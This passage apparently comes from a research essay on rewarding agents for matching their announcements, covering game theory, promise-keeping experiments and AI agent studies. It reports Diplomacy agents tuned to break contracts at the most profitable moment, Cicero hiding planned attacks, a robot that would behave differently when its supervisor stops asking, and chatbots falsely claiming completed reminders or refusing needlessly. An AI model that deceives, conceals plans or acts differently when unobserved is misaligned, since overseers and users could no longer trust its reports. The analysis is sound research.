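This is the conforming threshold from earlier, with a loss that shrinks as the hunter's trust in its partner grows. Without a bonus, the hunter needs to be at least 7/8 sure that its partner will hunt stag. At λ = 3 it needs to be only 1/2 sure, and above λ = 7 it hunts stag even if it expects to be alone.

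Aumann argued that the listener learns nothing from hearing "stag". Each hunter wants the other to hunt stag whatever it plans to do itself, because its own payoff then rises from 0 to 9 if it hunts stag and from 7 to 8 if it hunts rabbits. A hunter who plans to hunt rabbits would therefore say "stag" too. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, "stag" is self-committing, since a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to hunt stag. But it isn't self-signalling, which would require the speaker to want to be believed only when the message is true.

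A fairly small bonus λ answers this objection. A hunter that says "stag" and then hunts rabbits gets at most 8, but one that says "rabbits" and hunts them gets at least 7 + λ. If λ is more than 1, lying is worse whatever the partner does. A partner that knows about the bonus can work this out, believe the message "stag", and hunt stag too. When both players reason this way, a bonus just above 1 is enough, although it would take a bonus of 7 to make the speaker hunt stag alone.

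Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would help people in this game even without a bonus. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this with students in Barcelona, who played three stag hunts, one of them with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. They played ten rounds for small sums, with randomly drawn partners. Without messages, they chose stag 35% of the time. When one player in each pair first wrote down their intended choice, 95% of the messages announced stag, and the senders followed through on 94% of those.

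Charness also reversed the order, so that senders chose their action first and then wrote the message, and receivers knew this. Senders still announced stag 82% of the time, but they had chosen it in only 57% of those cases. Senders who had chosen rabbits announced stag in 63 of 95 cases.

In the reversed order, the sender has already acted, so the message can only report that action, truthfully or not. In the normal order, senders can still match their action to their message, and nearly all did. They could do so without having to care about keeping their word, because a sender who expects to be believed earns the most by hunting stag. However, the reversed order involved only six groups of six players, and the groups varied widely. When the sender announced stag, senders and receivers together chose it 7% of the time in one group and 100% in another.

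Talk may also work less well when both players speak. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had both players send messages at the same time in a similar game and concluded that their results supported Aumann. Charness reports that their players announced the stag option 81% of the time and chose it 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. When Charness used the same payoffs but let only one player speak, players chose the stag option 90% of the time. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether messages were sent on paper or by computer.

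### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate gives the speaker no such reason to keep it. With a common set of payoffs, the game is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If q is now the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 3q and defecting earns 1 + 4q. An agent that has promised to cooperate keeps its promise when λ > 1 + q. Trust in the partner makes the promise harder to keep, the opposite of its effect in the stag hunt, because defecting gains more when the partner is likely to cooperate. If λ is more than 2, the agent keeps its promise whatever the partner does. Charness ran a prisoner's dilemma with no bonus as a control, in which 79% of senders announced cooperation but only 10% of those followed through.

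However, an agent doesn't have to promise cooperation to earn the bonus. It can announce defection and then defect, much as some of the language models learned to announce their selfish choices truthfully. Suppose λ = 3 and both agents speak at the same time. Each will do what it announced, so an agent's total depends only on the two announcements:

| | Partner announces cooperation | Partner announces defection |
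|---|---|---|
| Announces cooperation | 6 | 3 |
| Announces defection | 8 | 4 |

This is the same prisoner's dilemma with 3 added to every payoff. The bonus has moved the dilemma from the actions to the announcements, and each agent does better by announcing defection. Taking turns doesn't help, since the second speaker gains by announcing defection whatever the first has said. Both agents therefore announce defection and then defect, as they said they would.

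### Conditional promises and reputation

A promise that depends on the other agent's promise can solve this problem. Suppose an agent can say, "I will cooperate if you make this same promise, and otherwise I will defect", and earns the bonus only by keeping the whole promise. With λ = 3, two agents that both make this promise get 6 each. If one announces defection instead, its partner's promise is then to defect too, so the agent that announced defection gets only 4. Making the conditional promise is therefore never worse than announcing defection, and it is better whenever the partner makes it too. For this to work, each agent has to see the other's promise before acting, and whoever awards the bonus has to check the condition as well as the action.

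A contract that takes effect only when both parties sign has the same structure, with a court in place of the bonus. *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025) shows that reputation can replace the court. In its simulations, 100 players meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Under the proposed strategy, a player agrees to a joint commitment only with a partner it thinks well of, cooperates if both agree, and defects otherwise. Everyone watches the games but judges players only on what they do under a joint commitment.

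A player that commits and then defects loses its good reputation, and players using this strategy will no longer commit with it. One that openly refuses to commit keeps its reputation but gets no cooperation from them, so announcing defection truthfully is no longer an advantage. The strategy became common in the simulations and kept cooperation high, even though observers sometimes mistook cooperation for defection or the reverse. In the model, however, everyone knows without error who has committed.

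Promises do much less to support cooperation when breaking them has no consequences. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, simulated players who could signal that they meant to cooperate. Defectors took over when any two players could meet and players strongly favoured copying whoever earned more. Cooperation could survive when players met only their four neighbours on a grid, because cooperators formed clusters and mostly dealt with one another.

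In larger groups, a promise can depend on how many others make it. In *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, Flores and Han (2024) had groups of five decide whether to commit to a shared project, with the commitment taking effect only if enough members joined. Fining members who committed and then defected helped most when the required number was high. When it was low, the surviving defectors were mostly players who had never committed, so the fine did not apply to them. Rewarding members who committed and then cooperated kept cooperation frequent whatever the required number. Players cannot earn this reward by announcing defection and then defecting, as they could with a match bonus. It is closer to the snack that children received only for true claims to have played with the blocks.

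### Chicken

A commitment can also help the speaker at the listener's expense. Suppose two robots arrive at opposite sides of a narrow door, and each can give way or push on:

| | Other gives way | Other pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Pushes on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Economists call this game chicken. If one robot is certain to push on, the other does better by giving way, since 2 is better than 0. A match bonus above 2 ensures that a robot that says "I'm pushing on" will do so, because 2 is the most it can lose by keeping to its message. The first robot to speak therefore gets 7 from the task, and the other gets 2.

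If the robots can't send messages and both use the same strategy, then in equilibrium each pushes on a third of the time and earns 4.67 on average. The announcement therefore raises the speaker's payoff by 2.33 and lowers the listener's by 2.67, so the total falls from 9.33 to 9. With other payoffs the total can rise, because the announcement prevents jams. For example, if going first were worth 9 instead of 7, the announcement would raise the total from 7.2 to 11, although the listener would still be worse off.

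The worst case is when both robots announce "I'm pushing on" at the same time. If λ is above 2, neither gives way, and they jam the door while each collects its bonus. With a smaller bonus, a robot that sees the other coming would still give way.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up options, provided others can see that they have done so. In the robots' case, the speaker gains only because the listener changes its action in response. The same is true in the stag hunt, where the listener gains too. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't help the speaker, because a selfish listener defects either way. If nobody hears the message, committing to it can only remove options.

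### When a promise binds too tightly

Heller and Sturrock (2017), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, describe the usual lesson of research since Schelling as being that the ability to commit is an advantage, and that more of it typically brings higher payoffs. Their own model is an exception. Two partners choose how much effort to put into a joint project. If one puts in x and the other y, the first earns

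xy − x² / (2ρ)

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and a higher ρ makes effort less costly. The best reply to y is ρy, which is always a little less than the partner's effort. Without promises, each undercuts the other until both do nothing.

Now let each partner first promise an effort s, and suffer a psychological cost of (k/2)(s − x)² if the effort they deliver differs from it. The number k measures how much they dislike breaking their word. Unlike a match bonus, this cost is tiny for small shortfalls and grows quickly for large ones. The best effort becomes

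x = ρ(y + ks) / (1 + ρk)

Suppose ρ = 0.9 and nobody can promise more than 10. If k = 1 for both partners, they can settle on promising 10 and delivering 9. If k = 10, each would deliver almost everything they promised, but each now gains by promising about 3% less than the other, so their promises and effort both shrink to nothing. As in the prisoner's dilemma with a large match bonus, they are now tempted to promise less rather than to break their promises.

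Heller and Sturrock also ask how much aversion to breaking one's word would evolve. If players can usually see how averse a partner is, the population settles on a moderate level of aversion. Players then put in more effort than they would without promises, but less than would be best for both.

### Why people keep promises

In the experiments in *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006), keeping a promise costs money. Player A can opt out, which gives both players $5, or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gives B $10 and gives A $12 unless the die shows a 1, in which case A gets nothing. A selfish B would never roll, so B would keep a promise to roll only if breaking it felt worse than losing $4.

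Without messages, 44% of B players chose to roll, compared with 67% when B could first write to A. Messages from A to B didn't raise the share, which was 39%. In a second version, where opting out paid each player $7, letting B write raised the share from 25% to 49%. Across both versions, 79% of the B players who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who didn't promise. However, people who already meant to roll may have been more willing to promise it.

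Charness and Dufwenberg think the explanation is guilt aversion, meaning that people feel bad when they give others less than those others expected. Let τ be B's estimate of how likely A thinks it is that B will roll. B then believes that A expects 10τ dollars, and rolls if

10γτ > 4

where γ is B's sensitivity to guilt. A promise works by raising τ. In every treatment, the B players who rolled gave higher estimates of what A expected than those who didn't. But as Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, points out, people who plan to roll may simply assume that others can predict it.

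Alternatively, people may dislike breaking their word regardless of what anyone expects. This resembles a match bonus, which is the same λ whether or not anyone is relying on the message. If nobody heard the corridor robot say "left", guilt aversion would give it no reason to wait for the crowd to clear, but a match bonus still would.

Vanberg designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. Pairs of students in Jena exchanged messages, usually promising to roll if chosen, and then chance decided which of them would make the choice. In half the pairs, the chooser got a new partner, who wasn't told about the switch. The chooser could read the new partner's earlier conversation and see whether someone else had promised to roll.

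People who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when they still faced the partner they had promised, but 54% of the time when they faced someone who had received the same promise from another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated their partner's expectation that they would roll at 0.80 and 0.76 respectively, which was not a significant difference. If guilt about disappointing those expectations were the whole explanation, the two groups should have rolled at almost the same rate. A difference in honesty between the groups is also unlikely to explain the gap, because chance decided who switched partners. The result suggests that people care about having made the promise themselves, at least when they face the person they made it to.

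Other evidence partly conflicts with this. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), B players could send only a ready-made promise instead of writing freely. These promises led to much the same behaviour as no messages at all, which is hard to explain if breaking any promise feels equally bad. Charness and Dufwenberg found that the results mainly supported guilt aversion. The games also differ. Vanberg's players exchanged promises before they knew who would choose, which may have created a stronger bond. Both guilt aversion and a dislike of breaking promises may well influence people.

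Concern about what an outside observer would think does not seem to explain the results of the 2006 experiment. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the experiment with a double-blind procedure meant to remove that concern. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

A dislike of breaking promises can also change what people say. In *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap*, Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli (2021) ran a game in which some players gained from cooperating if their partner did, while others always earned more by defecting. Nobody knew which kind of partner they had. Each player could promise to cooperate at no charge, but about half of those who always earned more by defecting made no promise. Since they gained nothing by staying silent, they apparently didn't want to make a promise they would break.

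Their silence made the promises more informative. Players who wanted to cooperate averaged 30.8 points, compared with 21.7 when nobody could send messages. When each promise carried a 3-point fee, they averaged 26.8, because many of them also stopped making promises.

### Contracts and sanctions in Diplomacy

Similar problems arise in the board game Diplomacy, which is much longer. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and a unit often needs another player's support to advance. In each round the players negotiate and then reveal their moves at the same time, and the rules don't enforce agreements. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind started with agents that had learned to play without talking, and gave them ways to agree on contracts for the next turn.

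In one version, two agents could agree not to attack each other, and in the other, they could agree on every move each would make. The agents simulated what might happen under different contracts and looked for ones that benefited both sides. A contract took effect only if both accepted it, so agreeing to one was a conditional promise.

At first the contracts were binding, because the program removed every move that would break one. When agents could agree on exact moves, they won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents. With peace contracts alone, they won up to 56% more often.

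The researchers then added agents that could break contracts. The more sophisticated kind accepted a contract, assumed the other side would honour it, and looked for its own best move. These agents won two to three times as often as the ones that always honoured their contracts. Agents that keep every agreement do well among themselves, but others can exploit them.

Sanctions largely removed the advantage of breaking contracts. A sanctioning agent kept its own contracts, but if another agent broke a contract with it, the sanctioner spent the rest of the game trying to maximise its own chance of winning minus the offender's. When most players were sanctioners, agents that broke contracts whenever it looked profitable won less often than the sanctioners did. Refusing to negotiate with an offender was a weaker defence.

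Kramár and colleagues tuned an agent to break contracts at the best moment against six sanctioning agents. It waited until the immediate gain was large enough and its opponents were weak enough. With peace contracts, the best version honoured 99.8% of them and won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioners. With contracts on exact moves, it honoured 99.7% and won only 1.0% more often. It broke peace contracts on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. The penalty from sanctions is the damage that others can still do, so unlike a fixed λ, it shrinks towards the end of the game, as they run out of time or strength to retaliate.

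Punishing an offender also reduces the punisher's own chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to stable. If the agents kept learning, some might stop punishing or start breaking contracts. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, might help.

### Is a message honest if the speaker makes it true later?

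Suppose the robot planned to take the right-hand door, said "left", and then went left because it had said so. Whether it was honest depends partly on how the listener understood the message.

The message accurately predicted what the first robot would do. A second robot that heard "left" relied on it, used the right-hand door and got through safely. It would have been no better off if the first robot had planned to go left all along.

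But listeners often take "I will go left" as a sign of what the speaker wants or knows, for example that it prefers the left door or has seen a crowd behind the right one. Either conclusion would be wrong here. Similarly, an agent that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma because λ = 3 makes its promise hold has not shown that it cares about its partner, and it would defect without the bonus. Farrell and Rabin's tests are about whether the speaker will do what it says, and a message can pass them without revealing why. The Diplomacy agent that honoured 99.8% of its peace contracts did so because breaking them early would have made it lose games.

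Whether the message was true as a statement of intention also depends on what the robot was set to do when it spoke. If it had no plan but always keeps its word, saying "left" gave it the intention to go left, so the message was true. If it was still set to go right and said "left" to mislead someone, the message was false, even if the bonus later made it go left. An observer would see the same message and the same move in both cases.

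A robot trying to get through a door needs only a correct prediction of the agent's action, but a supervisor who asks about an agent's plans may want to know what it would have done without being asked. For example, a robot might prefer the right door but say "left" every morning when its supervisor asks, and then go left to match its answer. Its answers are always true, but they will lead the supervisor to expect it to go left on the first morning that nobody asks, when it will go right.

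## When acting on an earlier message harms the task

A courier must deliver a parcel by one of two routes and announces its choice before setting out. Route A is worth 10 if it is open and 4 if it is blocked, and route B is always worth 8. The courier learns whether A is blocked only after announcing its choice. It can still take either route, but it earns a match bonus of λ = 5 for taking the one it announced. For now, nobody else hears the announcement.

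Without the bonus, the courier would take A when it is open and B when it is blocked. With the bonus, it always takes the route it announced. If it announced A and A is blocked, staying with A earns 4 + 5 = 9, while switching to B earns 8. If it announced B and A is open, staying with B earns 13, while switching to A earns 10. Announcing A therefore earns 15 on open days and 9 on blocked ones, while announcing B earns 13 every day. The courier can work this out before it speaks, so it announces A only if the chance of a blockage is below one in three.

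| Chance that A is blocked | Route announced and taken | Task value without bonus | Task value with λ = 5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | 9.8 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| 20% | A | 9.6 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| 40% | B | 9.2 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| 60% | B | 8.8 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 90% | B | 8.2 | 8.0 | 0.2 |

The loss peaks at 1.33, when the chance of a blockage is one in three. The loss disappears when the courier knows whether the road is blocked before it speaks, because it can then announce the better route.

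### Ignoring news

When the chance of a blockage is 20%, the courier announces A and takes it even on days when it knows the road is blocked. On each of those days, it gives up 4 in task value. Because its route never depends on the road news, it would deliver just as well without a radio.

An engineer who watched only the total reward and the rate of agreement would miss the problem, because both would go up. A courier that announced A but switched to B on blocked days would earn 13.6 on average, including bonuses. The courier that ignores the news earns 13.8, so training favours it, although its deliveries are worth 0.8 less.

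An announcement of a whole plan is more exposed to news than an announcement of one move. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out how far damage can spread through a plan whose steps depend on one another. If one of n steps fails at random, the agent has to recheck an average of

1 + R/n

steps, where R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. For ten deliveries that must happen in strict order, the average is 5.5. For two independent chains of five deliveries it is 3, and for ten unrelated deliveries it is 1. A single piece of news can therefore cast doubt on more than half of a strictly ordered plan, and an agent with a large match bonus for every announced step would have a reason to carry on with all of it.

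Language-model agents can do much better when they revise their plans. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents planned a task on a website, explored the site and then planned again. They completed significantly more of their subgoals with the new plans, although these looked less like plans written by people. The share of perfect matches with human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in a formal planning language. This evidence bears only indirectly on conforming, because the agents were not rewarded for keeping their first plans. Such a reward would have given them a reason not to switch to the better ones.

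### Choosing a predictable action over a good one

When the chance of a blockage is 40%, the courier announces B, which is always passable, and takes it. But A is open on 60% of days and would have been worth 2 more on each of them. This loss is harder to notice than a drive into a blocked road because no trip goes wrong.

It also survives at smaller bonuses. With λ = 3, a courier that has announced A will switch to B when A is blocked, because keeping to A would lose 4. But if the chance of a blockage is above 40%, it still announces B and keeps to it, because passing up an open A loses only 2. At 50%, for example, its task value is 8 instead of 9. The bonus has to be below 2 before the courier uses the news whatever the chance of a blockage. (A mutual-information reward can have the opposite fault and encourage needless variety, as in the trivial task described earlier.)

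Choosing the more predictable action does no harm when the alternatives are equally good. *Predictability Awareness for Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (2024) tested this with robots at the corners of a square that had to swap places with the robots opposite. The researchers gave predictability a weight of 0, 2.5 or 5 in the robots' choices. Robots that took predictability into account agreed faster on how to pass each other and moved more smoothly. Passing on the left is as good as passing on the right, so the robots lost nothing by choosing the side that was easier to predict. The weight applied to movements rather than announcements, so the experiment tests the benefit of being predictable but not the effect of having sent an earlier message.

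### Following a random or mistaken message

The courier in these examples chooses its announcements well, given the bonus. Suppose instead that it announces A or B at random, as an agent may do if the match bonus is its message policy's only reward, and then takes the route it named. When the chance of a blockage is 20%, its task value averages 8.4, halfway between 8.8 for always taking A and 8 for always taking B. This average is 1.2 less than it could get by ignoring its announcements and choosing its route based on the news.

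A mistaken message can do more damage. If road A has closed for a month but the courier thinks it is blocked only one day in five, the courier will announce A every morning, hear that the road is closed, and take it anyway. Each delivery is worth 4 instead of 8 until the courier learns to announce B.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a system in which a language model fixes software bugs, across four models and eight variations on the instructed plan. The standard plan helped the agents fix more bugs, and periodic reminders of it reduced departures from the plan and improved results. But a poor plan left the agents worse off than no plan, and adding relevant phases early in the plan could also hurt, particularly if they didn't suit the model's own way of solving problems. These agents were following instructions rather than their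 own earlier messages, so the study concerns conforming only indirectly. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), which is about plans that agents choose for themselves, raises the same concern that an agent can carry out its plan faithfully and fail because the plan doesn't fit the environment.

An agent may also follow a bad message because it can't tell that the message is bad. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one language model, the planner, sets a subgoal and another, the actor, chooses the moves. They had both models report what they saw on the board of a grid game, such as where a box stood. The reports contradicted each other at least once in 85.0% of failed runs, while the actor strayed from its subgoal in only 31.1%. Contradictions also appeared in 82.9% of the runs in which the actor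 pursued every subgoal it received.

These percentages don't show that the contradictions caused the failures. Two copies of Claude Opus 5 contradicted each other at 26.5% of handovers. If that rate applied independently to each handover, a run with seven handovers would have an 88% chance of at least one contradiction, whether it succeeded or failed.

A controlled experiment by Li and colleagues is more convincing. They kept the subgoal and the actor's view of the board the same and changed only the extra information the actor received. When the subgoal was impossible, GPT-5.6-sol promptly handed it back to the planner in 0.4% of cases without extra information and in 94.5% of cases with the relevant facts. With random facts in the same format, the rate was 0.1%. So the model was able to reject an impossible instruction but almost never did so without the relevant facts.

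The researchers then built a system that points out contradictions and lets the two models discuss them before any move. With GPT-5.6-sol as planner and GPT-5.6-terra as actor, success on MiniGrid tasks rose from 38.6% to 54.4%. But two models can agree on something false. The researchers also trained smaller models to resolve contradictions. After discussion, 77.7% to 93.5% of those models' paired reports in a box-pushing game were consistent and correct, depending on the models used. In the rest, the two models still disagreed or shared an error. When GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra instead received the true state of the board, their success rate rose from 47.2% to 84.1%.

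Consistency in this study means that two models agree about the facts, not that one agent does what it said it would do. Still, misreading the board harmed the task even though the actor mostly followed its subgoals. A bonus for following the planner would reward the actor whether or not either model had read the board correctly.

### Promises the agent has no means to keep

Sometimes the agent cannot act on its message at all. A chatbot might say "I'll remind you tomorrow" although it won't run again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with 293 requests for reminders, alerts, callbacks and similar favours. Of the five setups tested, one had no tools, one had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the other three added a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to refer the request to a human.

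With no tools and no information about what they could do later, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of their replies. In 37.2% they promised something they couldn't do, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done it already. The researchers' automatic checker sometimes flagged replies that human annotators considered honest, but even after a correction for every such false alarm the failure rate was at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies. In 81.6% it openly declined the request or told users how to arrange the thing themselves. (It was also the judge, so it was marking its own replies.)

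Rewarding a chatbot for keeping promises can't make it send a reminder if it has no way to send one. It can only make its words match its actions by changing what it says. Models with a scheduler could have kept their promises by calling it before ending their reply. They often did, but 7.6% of the promises that needed such a call lacked one, not counting replies that mainly asked the user for details such as a time.

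Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the open models. The table shows the changes in percentage points. Needless refusals are refusals of requests that the model could have carried out, and nothing in the setup without tools could be carried out:

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what it can do after its reply | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
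| Instruct it to use the right tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The improvements came mostly from changes in the models' messages. The last remedy did not change their tool use at all, and the first two did not reduce the share of promises made without the necessary call to the scheduler. Similarly, some children in the do-say experiments came to match their words and deeds by making fewer claims.

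The study covers promises that were empty from the start, so it can't show whether models later act to match what they said. It does describe a harm missing from the courier example, which is that a user who relies on "I'll remind you" may not set an alarm.

### Keeping one's word when nobody relied on it

Suppose the courier has a partner who waits at the end of the announced route to carry the parcel onward. The partner gains R if the courier arrives by that route and nothing otherwise. When the chance of a blockage is 20% and the courier has announced A, keeping to A on a blocked day loses 4 in task value and gives the partner R, so it raises the total value only if R is more than 4.

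When the chance that A is blocked is 40%, the courier announces B and takes it, which is worth 8 + R to the two of them. If they had instead agreed that the courier would announce A and switch to B whenever A was blocked, the plan would be worth 9.2 + 0.6R. Announcing B and keeping to it is better if R is more than 3. Reliably announcing the less valuable route can therefore be worthwhile if the partner needs to know where to wait.

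The courier ignores all of this. With λ = 5, it behaves as though a partner always had 5 at stake. If R is 6, driving into the blocked road gains the pair 2. If R is 1, it loses them 3, and if nobody heard the announcement, it loses them the full 4. R can also be small when somebody did hear it, because the partner may have planned to wait in the same place anyway or may be able to move to the other route in a minute. But a supervisor who reads the announcements counts as a partner if a broken one would mislead them.

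In the stag hunt and in the game with two robots at a narrow door, a commitment helped the speaker only because the listener changed its own action in response. Tewari reaches a related result for plans that go wrong halfway. The agent can patch the old plan or make a new one. The patched plan is worth Δ less but changes fewer steps, and each changed step has a price σ because other people or agents have planned around it. If the effort of planning is negligible, the agent should keep the patched plan when

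σ × (steps changed by the new plan − steps changed by the patch) > Δ

Suppose the patch changes 2 steps, the new plan changes 14, and the patched plan is worth 6 less than the new one. The patch is then the better choice if σ is above 0.5. The courier on a blocked road is the simplest case. Keeping to A changes no steps and switching changes one. Δ is 4 and the penalty for the change is R, so keeping to A is better if R > 4, as before.

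New plans can differ greatly from old ones. Tewari cites an experiment by Fox and colleagues in which repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the original plan, while replanning changed 66.0%. Making a new plan also used to be slow, which was another reason to patch the old one. That reason fades as language models reduce the effort of planning, and Tewari proves that when replanning takes no effort, the only reason left for keeping a worse plan is that others depend on it. The proof holds within the model, which takes σ as given and doesn't describe how others would respond to a change of plan. Tewari checked the results numerically, not with working agents.

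### The case for not reconsidering

The courier hears about the road without having to check, but agents usually have to spend time or computation to find out whether a plan is still good. Suppose, ignoring the bonus, that checking the road reduces the courier's task value by 1. If p is the chance of a blockage, taking A without checking is worth 10 − 6p on average, and checking first and then choosing the better route is worth 9 − 2p. The two are equal at p = 25%. The courier does better not to check when p is lower (9.4 against 8.8 at 10%) and to check when p is higher (8.4 against 8.2 at 30%).

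Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid whose contents change while the agent is acting. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering what to do, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they dropped plans that had become useless. None of these agents sent messages, so the experiments tested persistence with a plan rather than with an announcement.

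In *Predictability Versus Responsiveness* (Durfee and Lesser, 1988), agents in a simulated network worked on a shared problem. They told one another their current local plans and used these to build partial plans for the group. An agent whose plan changed had to decide whether to spend time and effort reworking the group's plans or carry on predictably with slightly outdated ones. If a courier is running four minutes late and agreeing on a new timetable would take everyone ten minutes, the old timetable is probably good enough. The experiments compared different balances between predictability and responsiveness. The agents received no bonus for keeping to a plan, and were meant to be predictable so that the others could plan around them.

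The philosopher Michael Bratman made the general case for stable plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People have limited time to think. Once they have settled a question, they and the people around them can stop thinking about it and build other plans on the answer. Someone who reopened every decision at every piece of news would lose these benefits. For Bratman, whether it is reasonable to leave a decision closed depends largely on whether the habit of doing so serves the person well. Sticking to a plan can therefore be reasonable even when reconsidering it would have led to a better one. Tewari names Bratman's account as the philosophical root of the penalty for changing a plan.

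This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks an agent should always be ready to change its mind, and it justifies a courier that doesn't check a road that is rarely blocked. It doesn't justify a courier that takes A after hearing that A is blocked, because that courier no longer saves any effort by not reconsidering. Bratman also denied that merely intending to do something adds a reason to do it, because people could then make a bad action reasonable just by deciding on it. A match bonus works this way, since the courier adds 5 to the value of taking A by saying "A".

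The bonus can also discourage an agent from seeking new information. Tewari shows that checking the damage to a plan has value only if the result could change what the agent does next. With λ = 5, the state of the road never changes the courier's route, so the courier has no reason to check it, however little checking reduces task value. Suppose the chance of a blockage is 30% and a check reduces task value by only 0.1. Without the bonus, the courier would check and average a task value of 9.3. With the bonus, it announces A, doesn't check, and averages 8.2.

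## Reward and system designs that limit the harm

With a match bonus of λ = 5, the courier drives down a road it knows is blocked, even if nobody is waiting at the other end. A designer could lower the bonus, but a bonus below 2 never makes the courier keep an announcement it would otherwise break. The alternatives are to change what the bonus trains or which broken messages count against the agent.

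### Rewarding only the messages

A designer can train the message policy on agreement and the action policy on the task alone. The courier then takes the better route every day and learns to announce the one it is more likely to take. When the chance of a blockage is 20%, it announces A, and its deliveries are worth 9.6 on average. That is the same as with no bonus, and higher than the 8.8 it averages when the bonus also trains the action policy.

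This design favours reporting, but listeners get wrong announcements because the courier speaks before it hears the road news. One announcement in five is wrong when the chance of a blockage is 20%, and half are wrong when it is 50%, however long the training lasts.

The closest evidence comes from Pres and colleagues, whose explanation training made a model's stated rules better predictors of its refusals. However, the model was stating general rules, not announcing its next move.

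The bonus can still affect the agent's actions if the algorithm counts later bonuses when it scores an action, because it will then favour actions that make those bonuses easier to earn. Eccles and colleagues avoided this by adding their incentive for informative messages to the training loss, the quantity the algorithm minimises, and not to the game's score.

The bonus can also affect an agent's actions through shared layers. In Treasure Hunt, each agent's messages and movements came from separate output layers on top of one recurrent network. The pseudocode marks where gradients should stop for the listener's incentive, but not for the speaker's. Training the messages could therefore change the features the speaker used to choose its movements. This may have done no harm, since the shared network may simply have kept more information about what the speaker had seen.

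An engineer can check whether the agreement reward leaks into the action policy by calculating the reward's gradient with respect to every weight the policy uses. All of these gradients should be zero. If they aren't, a stop-gradient will fix the problem by letting the message layer read the shared features while preventing the agreement reward from changing them. The message layer can then use only the features learned from the task. That may be enough, since Lowe and colleagues found that even a random message layer produced most of the agreement in their games.

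### Writing the message from a plan

An agent can also first decide what to do and then write a message that fits. This favours reporting too, and it needs no reward for agreement. Meta used this design for Cicero, a system that plays Diplomacy against people and negotiates in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero averaged more than twice the score of its human opponents over 40 online games.

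Before each message, a planning module predicted what the other players would do and chose orders for Cicero's own units. It also chose orders for the recipient, preferring the plausible moves that helped Cicero most. A language model then wrote a message to fit both sets of orders.

Training the language model required human messages paired with the plans behind them. The players' final orders did not reliably reveal those plans, because people lie and change their minds, so the researchers trained another model to infer each sender's apparent plan from the conversation up to that message. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that they left out the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, judged by how likely the next turn was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

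Diplomacy experts rated messages in 126 situations and found 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board and the conversation but not the plan. Cicero also used a filter to discard messages that made the planned orders seem less likely. In a test with only 20 mismatches, the filter caught 65% of them and also discarded 24% of the other messages.

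The plan could change during a turn. Cicero recalculated it after every message it sent or received, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version. It chose the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 · log τ(a)

where u(a) is the share of the final score that Cicero could expect, and τ(a) is the probability that a human player would choose a after the same conversation on the same board. The second term works like a very small match bonus. If a human would be ten times as likely to make the agreed move as some other move, the agreed move gains 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007. Cicero would therefore abandon the agreement for an extra 0.7 percentage points of the score, when an average player's share is about 14%.

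Messages written from true plans can give away an attack in a war game, so Cicero's designers also added a filter for this. The filter estimated how well Cicero's planned orders would do after each of eight possible messages, and discarded the worst three if the estimates differed enough. Cicero could thus hide an attack by talking about something else.

Messages were also tied to the plan only for the current turn. For later turns, the language model received orders from a model that imitated human players, so a promise of a lasting alliance had no strategic plan behind it.

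### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

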